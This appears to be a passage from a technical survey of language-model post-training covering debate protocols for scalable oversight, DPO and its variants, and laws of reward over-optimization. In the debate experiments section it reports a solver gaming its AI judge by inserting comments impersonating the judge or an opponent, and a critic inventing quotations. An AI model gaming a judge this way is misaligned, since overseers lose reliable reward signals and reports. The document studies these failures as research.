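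### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics problems, with human judges. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, and Barnes and Christiano introduced rules against them. For example, debaters used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To counter this, Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued.

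Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a fatal error without either side knowing where it is. The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is wrong, but can only respond that each step has a small chance of being false.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a large number that is the product of two primes. An honest debater can use a fast test to show that the number has prime factors, and can prove that the test works. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. One of these two claims must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would need to know something about where the factors lie, and a debater who could always do that could factor the number. The dishonest debater can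 likewise claim that the proof of the fast test contains an error somewhere.

A judge might see through this trick, since factoring is obviously harder than checking a proof. But Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and as far as they could tell, these looked just like honest ones. To build one, the debater picks a plausible subclaim that would support the answer and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many rounds of this, the argument rests on several substantial false claims, and nobody has kept track of which ones.

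Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks a single step will find it correct 999 times in 1,000, compared with every time in a sound argument. Honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano started to write out two, and each had about 30 claims when less than half of the tree was complete. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim at the bottom of the tree.

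They concluded that the hope based on the 2018 theorem had been too optimistic. If debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify within that limit. An expert may be justifiably confident in an answer from experience, yet have no step-by-step argument that a layperson could check.

### Two repairs and their new assumptions

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the assumption of unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time. In the simplest version with cross-examination, Alice writes out her entire argument, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Alice can't rely on an argument she has only sketched, because Bob can inspect every step.

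This requires a complete argument, short enough for a model to write out, that people could check step by step given enough time. For a large program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The debaters must also be able to predict how people would judge each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate what AI systems can do.

Human judgments also vary from person to person, so the theorem's third assumption limits how much small changes in these judgments can affect the conclusion. If the probability of a "yes" changes by at most δ on every question, the probability of the final conclusion may change by at most Kδ. A small K is harmless, but in an argument with 1,000 steps that all have to be right, K can be as large as about 1,000, and the number of human answers the judge needs grows with K².

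Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to human raters and compares their answers with her prediction. The paper describes the amount of human judgment as constant because it doesn't grow with the length of the argument. With the paper's constants and K equal to 1, the share of raters who find a clear flaw has to match Alice's prediction to within 1 in 600, and the protocol collects 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million, answers to this one question. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The original proof wasn't designed to keep the number of answers small, but that number also grows with K, and would reach 2 billion with K equal to 10.

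The second repair keeps the efficiency of the claim tree but changes what the two debaters do. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has Alice, the prover, split her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true, rather than find the false one. Alice must then choose one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low.

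Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice's reward depends on how wrong a probability she can find, but she has no better information than Bob, so she can't reliably find one that is badly wrong. If she obfuscates again in the next round, Bob's error shrinks further. The theorem shows that Bob can always use a limited amount of extra computation to find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth.

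Alice's job is now harder when she is honest, because Bob can attack a sound argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. The theorem therefore assumes that Alice can correctly answer every subquestion her argument raises, and that the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being judged wrongly, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is small. For example, if two-thirds of a set of studies support a drug, a sixth of all the studies would have to be overturned before the majority disappeared, and ρ is 4. In a chain of q subclaims that must all be right, ρ equals q. This is the largest value possible for any argument with q subclaims, so the assumption is a real restriction only when ρ is much smaller than q. If no stable argument exists, Alice loses even though she is right. The protocol is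 designed to reject sound but unstable arguments so that it is safe against obfuscated ones.

The numbers in this theorem are discouraging too. It guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the claim tree and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. With ρ equal to 4 and a depth of 10, that is about 1 in 4 million. A developer would have to train on reward differences this small, or hope that the real differences are much larger than guaranteed. The limit on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), because the proof uses a probability for every combination of answers to the q subclaims. If the drug question involves 30 studies, this factor is about 10²⁷. A trained model might estimate the probabilities well with far less computation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

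The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three authors who joined later found and corrected the error, and the revised paper is dated July 2026.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge can decide anything debate can decide by consulting the transcript a number of times proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. This leaves the judge with very little work, but it uses the 2018 PSPACE result, so the problem of limited debaters remains. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single prover and no opponent.

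### Experiments with human and AI judges

The theorems describe a perfect judge and optimal play. Experiments have tested both, and the most recent ones focus on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. In a comparison condition, they talked to one AI consultant arguing for a single answer, which could be wrong. The five experiments had 507 human participants.

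| Judge and procedure | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People, debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Groups of people, weighted voting after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

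Debate helped people, but single judges still reached only 57.6% accuracy on questions with two possible answers. With roughly a hundred participants per experiment, this is not clearly better than chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit also carries over to related subtopics, but their p-value of 1.0 doesn't support this. Results for AI judges varied by model, and debate gave no comparable gain in most settings. The AI results matter for training because human judges are too slow and expensive to score every response.

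Human judges are also open to manipulation. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative rhetoric shifted the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it.

The experiment closest to real post-training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, which was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that saw the solution and argued against it before the judge decided. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in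 its favor, and the critic received the rest. A third version rewarded the model for matching the correct answers, to show what was achievable.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. More importantly, the baseline's accuracy fell later in training while its reward kept rising, which is reward over-optimization. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every response. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Part of this difference could come from slower training, because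 the debate runs had a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and used only half of each batch to train the solver.

Debate worked only after the team limited the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques kept getting longer, the judge favored the longer text, and the critic won on nearly every problem. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it, and they set limits of 50 to 150 words. Their debates consist of a solution, a critique and sometimes a rebuttal, with no claim tree and no probabilities for subclaims, so none of the theorems on obfuscation applies to them. As with PPO, developers kept the general form of the theory and found the setting that made it work by experiment.

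Some of their results also bear on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The team told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to object to them because it earned nothing by agreeing. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations, which the judge often failed to catch. Letting the solver reply then helped the judge considerably, which fits the idea that further rounds expose false claims. In a separate test, they rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side it favored. The critic learned this only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognize correct solutions when rewarded for that directly.

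*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems without training the debaters. Debate helped only where the critic could tell whether an answer was right better than the judge could alone. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made no difference. If that is typical, the judge may benefit mainly from a second opinion, whereas the theory attributes the power of debate to long exchanges.

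Earlier studies of debate gave mixed results, depending largely on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. According to Carro and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues, short debates didn't help people answer difficult reading questions in 2022. Debate did better in 2023 and 2024, when debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When judge and debaters had the same information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A quotation from a hidden text is easy to verify, so the successes in 2023 and 2024 don't show that judges can follow reasoning beyond their own ability.

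In the first debate experiment, by Irving and colleagues in 2018, two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier, which had to decide between their claims. With six randomly chosen pixels, the classifier recognized 59.4% of digits. When an honest and a dishonest debater chose the pixels, it sided with the honest one in 88.9% of cases. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, so they came close to the optimal play the theorem assumes. Getting that close by search is feasible for six pixels, but not for an argument in ordinary language.

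As of late 2026, there is no public evidence that any developer trains production models through debate. Kenton and colleagues, whose company is well placed to do so, call their work an early step and list the obstacles. Debate training takes more steps than the baseline, complicates the code, and hasn't yet been shown to work on tasks without checkable answers, which are the tasks that need it. None of the choices taken from the six published recipes involves a debate. The closest is in *DeepSeek-V4*, where the policy judges responses against written criteria, but no opponent argues the other side. Closed laboratories publish too little about their training to rule out that one of them already uses a critic to do this.

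## Direct preference optimization, a training method derived from a formula

Direct preference optimization (DPO) stays much closer to its theory than PPO or debate training, where developers kept the outline of a theory and found the working settings by experiment. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the DPO loss function by rearranging the KL-regularized objective. Papers on DPO usually write the strength of the KL penalty as β instead of λ.

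### The exact solution

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the policy's probability of writing response y, π₀(y) the base model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The objective is the average of r(y) − λ ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the responses the policy writes. Deriving the policy that maximizes this objective takes three steps.

1. Since r equals λ ln exp(r/λ), the reward can move inside the logarithm. The expression becomes −λ ln[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ))].
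2. The new denominator is the base model's probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products don't add up to 1, so divide them by their sum, Z. This gives a proper probability distribution, q(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z.
3. The objective is now λ ln Z − λ KL(π ‖ q). Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore q.

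The optimal policy multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the base model gives a plain answer with reward 0 90% of the time and a better answer with reward 1 10% of the time. With λ = 0.5, the weights before rescaling are 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the better answer's probability rises to 45%. With λ = 0.1, it rises above 99.9%.

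Earlier papers had derived this solution, but it was hard to use because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Developers therefore used reinforcement learning to approach the optimum step by step.

### From the solution to a loss function

Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead of the policy:

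r(y) = λ ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + λ ln Z.

Z is still there, but human comparisons make it possible to remove it. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same λ ln Z, and it cancels in the subtraction. What remains is

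probability of the observed preference = σ(λ × [log-ratio of the preferred response − log-ratio of the other]),

where a response's log-ratio is ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]. The DPO loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, averaged over the dataset.

For a pair with λ = 0.1 and log-ratios of +2 and −1, the policy gives the preferred response about 7.4 times the base model's probability and the other response about 0.37 times. The log-ratios differ by 3, and multiplying by λ gives 0.3, so the predicted preference is σ(0.3) = 0.574. The loss is 0.554, down from 0.693 before training, when both log-ratios were zero. The next update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, each with a weight of 0.1 × (1 − 0.574), or about 0.043. This weight shrinks as the prediction improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without the weighting.

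A prediction of 90% would require a difference of about 22 nats. Log-ratios add up over tokens, so in a 200-token response this difference could come from a change of only 0.11 nats per token.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the substitution loses no generality. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Apart from such constants, every reward function corresponds to some policy, so the policy can replace the reward model. The proof assumes that the policy can assign any set of probabilities to the responses.

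A developer can compute everything in the DPO loss from two models and a table of comparisons. The loss includes no unspecified constant and no feature of the true reward that nobody can measure. The derivation uses only one inequality, that KL divergence can't be negative, and it becomes an equality at the optimum.

### Why developers took it up

DPO replaces both the reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop of RLHF with a single loss on a fixed dataset, so the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training. Its core takes about four lines of code. Lambert estimates that developers can halve peak memory by computing the base model's probabilities once, before training.

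The first results were good too. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges chose DPO over PPO in 58% of direct comparisons. The paper appeared in May 2023, when many groups outside the large laboratories were struggling to reproduce RLHF.

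Adoption still took several months. According to Lambert, people first had to find suitable data and settings that the derivation doesn't supply, especially surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β, an open chat model, started the trend in October 2023, and Tülu 2 followed that autumn. Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and Tülu 3 all used DPO or a variant in 2024.

### Preferences that are nearly unanimous

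The first major criticism came from Google DeepMind in the same month as Zephyr-β. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) considered the case where everyone prefers one response to another. The Bradley–Terry model can produce a preference probability of 1 only if the difference in rewards is infinite. The exact solution then gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of λ, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy.

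People rarely all prefer the same response, but preference datasets often don't show this. If 80% of people would prefer a response and the dataset contains only one person's judgment, the response will usually appear to be preferred 100% of the time. DPO can then keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses without limit. Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF had some protection against this because, in practice, developers regularize the reward model and it doesn't fit the comparisons perfectly, so its rewards stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lost this protection.

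Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the probability of being preferred, instead of a reward that can grow without limit. Its loss is (gap − 1/(2λ))², where the gap is the difference between the two log-ratios. The table shows the gap that minimizes each loss when many people judge the same pair and λ is 0.1.

| Share who prefer the first response | Best gap for DPO, in nats | Best gap for IPO, in nats |
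|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | Infinite | 5.0 |

If each pair has only one judgment, every pair falls in the last row. IPO then gives every pair the same finite target instead of an infinite one, even if people would be almost evenly split on some pairs and nearly unanimous on others. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for this uniform target.

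Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with a few possible responses. Their theory came before DPO was widely used, although Rafailov and colleagues had noticed a slight decline late in one run and wondered whether it was reward over-optimization. Researchers have since used IPO in other work, such as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which includes an IPO-based version of its safety training and lists bounded preferences as one of IPO's advantages. But none of the four 2025 recipes that Lambert describes in *Lecture 6* of the textbook's accompanying course uses IPO.

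### Responses missing from the data

The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, so a policy can move probability to other responses without changing the loss. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses. The base model gives each of the first two a probability of 0.5 and never writes the third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the second response has a probability of zero and the first has any probability above zero. A policy that writes the third response 90% of the time and the first 10% of the time therefore minimizes the loss. The KL-regularized objective rules out this policy, because the divergence is infinite when a policy writes something the base model never writes.

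Xu and colleagues use this example to prove that PPO's possible solutions are a strict subset of DPO's. The proof that the subset is strict requires the third response to have zero probability, but a language model gives every response at least a tiny probability. If the third response has a probability of one in a million and λ is 0.1, the same policy is the exact solution for a reward model that scores the third response about 1.5 higher than the first. That reward model fits the single comparison equally well, so using a separate reward model can lead to the same mistake, as Xu and colleagues recognize. PPO's advantage is more practical: it samples responses as it trains, so the KL penalty acts on the policy's current responses, including those to prompts that have no comparisons.

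Xu and colleagues checked this on a small problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses rare. PPO also beat DPO in every test on dialogue and programming. This reverses the 2023 result, probably in part because they tuned PPO more thoroughly. They found that large batches, normalized advantages and a slowly updated reference model all helped.

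Developers had also noticed a related failure, in which even the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose the preferred response falls from a probability of 0.10 to 0.05, and the other from 0.10 to 0.005. The gap between their log-probabilities grows to 2.3 nats and the loss improves, but 0.145 of the probability has moved to responses outside the comparison. In *Understanding and Overcoming Failures of Language Model Finetuning*, Razin calls this likelihood displacement and lists six papers from 2024 that reported it before it was explained.

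This displacement is harmless if the probability goes to responses with a similar meaning. But Razin and colleagues found that it can go to responses with the opposite meaning, even when training uses one prompt and one-word answers. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. The model wrote two responses to each request, and a judge model ranked them. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so DPO lowered the probability of one refusal in favor of another. The model became less safe. In their theory, they attribute the displacement to the geometry of the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent text inside it, and they propose filtering the training pairs to prevent it.

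Fresh data is another remedy. Xu and colleagues found that DPO improves when the responses in the dataset resemble the model's own. Online versions of DPO collect new comparisons of the model's own responses during training. Switching from DPO to IPO wouldn't be enough, because *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that both need data covering all possible responses, whereas RLHF needs coverage only near the base model.

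Developers have partly adopted this remedy. Tülu 3 included responses from the model being trained, and Liquid AI's LFM2 used partly online data. But Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took their preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and their rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. This approach is based on the idea that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than which model wrote the responses.

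### Networks that can't express every reward

Rafailov and colleagues' proof that DPO loses no generality assumes that the policy can set the probability of each response independently. Gopalan (2025) points out in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* that a network with a few billion parameters can't do this, because changing its parameters to adjust one response also affects others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO then finds the reward function closest to the true one among those the network can express. Response pairs with more comparisons count for more in measuring closeness.

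Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one parameter, θ. The responses' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. The base model has θ = 0 and gives each response a probability of one third. Suppose almost all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first wins 73% of them, and DPO raises θ to match that rate, which gives θ = 1 when λ = 1. The probability of the best response falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85.

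Reinforcement learning on the true reward would have lowered θ and improved the policy. DPO would have done the same if most comparisons had been between the first two responses. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. Full coverage doesn't help either, because the base model already gives every response a probability of one third.

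Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number for each response in the dataset. These numbers can absorb the part of the reward that the network can't express, and a penalty keeps them from absorbing anything that would change the policy reinforcement learning would find. The researchers compared AuxDPO with other methods on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, using Llama 3.1 8B. DPOP, another variant of DPO, is designed to stop the preferred response from becoming less likely.

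| Method | Accuracy after training on general preferences | Accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.37% | 25.37% |
| DPO | 27.06% | 46.60% |
| IPO | 31.73% | 47.17% |
| DPOP | 32.64% | 48.25% |
| AuxDPO | 39.26% | 51.95% |

On another test, RewardBench 2, general preference training with DPO made a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model about 8% less accurate, while AuxDPO made it about 18% more accurate. These results don't establish that limited capacity caused DPO's problems, because the extra numbers could also help by absorbing noisy labels. The guarantee for AuxDPO applies only when λ is large enough to keep the policy close to the base model, but the failure in the three-response example can occur at any λ.

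Theory predicted this failure, but nobody has yet isolated it in a large production model. AuxDPO doesn't appear in any of the recipes Lambert describes.

### Preferences that no score can represent

Even a network of unlimited size can't fit some preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward difference is then 1 for each pair, so the difference between A and C is 2, and the model predicts that people prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the real figure is also 73%, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, although everyone could agree on the order A, B, C. A separate reward model has the same problem, since it also gives each response a single score.

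In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this mismatch using log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the first response in a pair wins. They add up the log-odds around each triangle of responses. In the example, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while the Bradley–Terry model requires 0. Their measure is the average of the squared sum over random triangles. They prove that a larger network can remove the error from limited capacity but not the error from this mismatch.

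They also show that if the average loss is x nats above the lowest possible value, the share of comparisons that the policy predicts correctly is at most √(2x) below the best achievable share. An excess of only 0.01 nats still allows a shortfall of up to 14 percentage points. Developers don't know the lowest possible loss either, so they can't compute the bound from a training log.

The triangle measure is easier to use. A developer could collect repeated judgments on a few sets of three responses and check whether the log-odds add up. If judges prefer one response in a pair 73% of the time, estimating the log-odds with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 130 judgments for that pair. Wills and colleagues published their analysis in October 2026, so developers have had little time to try this.

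### Where DPO stands in 2026

Some open recipes, including Olmo 3, still use DPO, but it is no longer central to post-training. Lambert thinks that DPO produces a good model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance. In several controlled comparisons, DPO performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning. Laboratories that already run reinforcement learning for reasoning also gain less from using DPO to avoid it.

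Lambert also argues that the choice between DPO and its many variants matters far less than the starting model and the data. If so, developers may gain more from spending a few hours improving their training pairs than from using a corrected loss, which may be why they have been quicker to change their data than to adopt IPO or AuxDPO.

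## The trade-off between reward and distance from the base model

The exact solution from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO also determines the most reward that any method can gain at a given KL divergence from the base model. Researchers first found this relationship empirically in 2022. A 2024 proof explained part of its shape, and an exact formula followed in 2026.

### Reward curves from Anthropic and OpenAI

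In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used PPO to train policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They used one to supply the reward during training and the other only to check the results. The gain in training reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, so doubling the gain took about four times the KL divergence.

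Bai and colleagues explained why reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence while the policy stays fairly close to the base model. A small change of size s in the policy changes the average reward by an amount proportional to s. The KL divergence starts at zero and can't be negative, so it grows with s². They also guessed that this square-root relationship might be an upper limit on reward.

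The two reward models agreed early in training, but later the second gave lower scores than the first, which suggests that the policy was exploiting the first one's errors. The KL penalty did little to prevent this. With λ at 0.001 and the KL typically below 100 nats, the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward, and Bai and colleagues wrote that it "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

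Tracking true quality along a whole training run would take a very large number of human judgments. At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used its judgments on 90,000 pairs of responses to train smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized a policy against each proxy. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the true reward:

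- d(α − βd) for best-of-N
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. With both, the true reward rises and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, a pattern called reward over-optimization. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the base model's level at twice that distance, where the KL is four times as large. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at 6.25 nats and the gain is gone at 25 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their true reward declined later.

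Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error and did not derive them. But they chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" shows how the selected response can change, although scores for a single prompt are less regular than the averages. Among 10 responses, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, at 0.23. Among 100, a response about a tornado had the highest, at 0.90, but its true score was −0.34, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge".

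DPO over-optimizes too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. A quadratic in d fits about as well, so their data don't favor either formula.

### Why the gain grows with the square root

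In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proved Bai and colleagues' guess, assuming that rewards are sub-Gaussian under the base model. This means roughly that extreme rewards are no more common than under a bell curve with some standard deviation σ.

1. For any function f of the response, the policy's average of f is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the base model's average of exp(f).
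2. Let f be t times the difference between a response's reward and the base model's average reward. By the assumption, the logarithm in step 1 is then at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t shows that the gain in reward is at most KL/t + tσ²/2.
3. This holds for every positive t. The best choice is t = √(2KL)/σ, which gives a gain of at most σ√(2KL).

This bound depends on the reward only through its distribution under the base model, so a better training algorithm can't exceed it. If extreme rewards are somewhat more common than the assumption allows, the bound gains a term proportional to the KL divergence itself.

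The same theory applies to best-of-N, which leaves the parameters alone but changes which responses users see. Rank all the base model's possible responses to a prompt from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary response is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, whereas the best of N has probability density Nu^(N−1) at rank u. The KL divergence between these two distributions is the integral of Nu^(N−1) × ln(Nu^(N−1)) from 0 to 1, which is

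ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 16, the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. This is an upper limit, which the KL reaches when rewards vary continuously, without ties. Mroueh extended an earlier proof of this limit; Gao and colleagues, among others, had treated the formula as exact. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, the KL of best-of-16 is about 0.69 nats.

Mroueh also tried to explain why the true reward eventually falls. If the proxy overestimates the true reward by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the KL, the upper bound on the true gain becomes σ√(2KL) minus a multiple of a KL divergence. This resembles Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve, also a square-root term minus a linear one. But the decline follows directly from the assumed overestimation, and the theorem doesn't explain why proxies have such errors.

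### From an upper limit to an exact one

At Apple, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replaced the upper limit with an equation. They started from the formula for the optimal policy π on which DPO is based, r(y) = λ ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + λ ln Z. Averaged over the policy's responses, the right-hand side is λ KL(π ‖ π₀) + λ ln Z. Averaged over the base model's responses, it is −λ KL(π₀ ‖ π) + λ ln Z. Subtracting the second from the first gives

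gain in reward = λ × [KL(π ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π)].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. The equation needs no assumption about how rewards are distributed. It also gives the limit on reward for any other method at the same KL(π ‖ π₀), because a policy with a higher reward at that KL would score better on the objective than π, which maximizes it.

Suppose rewards under the base model are normally distributed with variance 1, and λ is 0.5. The optimal policy multiplies each probability by exp(r/λ) and renormalizes, which shifts the reward distribution up by 1/λ = 2 without changing its width. The KL divergence between the two policies is then 2²/2 = 2 nats in each direction, and the gain in average reward is 0.5 × (2 + 2) = 2. Mroueh's bound also gives √(2 × 2) = 2, so the square-root law is exact for normally distributed rewards.

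The square-root bound isn't exact in general. In the two-answer example used earlier for DPO's exact solution, training with λ = 0.5 raised the better answer's probability from 10% to 45%. The KL divergences between the trained and base models are 0.41 and 0.29 nats in the two directions, and half their sum is 0.35, which equals the increase in average reward. The square-root bound with σ = 0.5, which is valid for any reward between 0 and 1, would allow a gain of 0.45.

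If rewards follow a bell curve, one can also calculate how close best-of-N comes to the limit, because its gain is the expected maximum of N draws from that curve.

| N | KL in nats | Gain from best-of-N | Limit at that KL | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 91% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 94% |
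| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 | 95% |

A simple method that needs no training therefore gets more than 90% of the possible gain in this case.

### Estimating the limit before training

The Jeffreys divergence depends on the optimal policy, which a developer doesn't have. Monteiro Paes and colleagues got around this by rewriting the gain as a covariance under the base model. If training uses reward r and a developer evaluates the result with another reward r′, then

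gain in r′ = covariance of r′ and exp(r/λ)/Z.

A developer can estimate this by sampling responses from the base model, weighting each one by exp(r/λ), and subtracting the unweighted average of r′ from the weighted average. The same weights give an estimate of the KL divergence.

This is enough to produce an over-optimization curve with four responses. Suppose their proxy rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3 and their true rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, so the proxy badly overrates the last response.

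| λ | KL in nats | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.34 | −0.19 |

As λ falls, the fourth response becomes the most likely. The true reward peaks early and then drops below the base model's level, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

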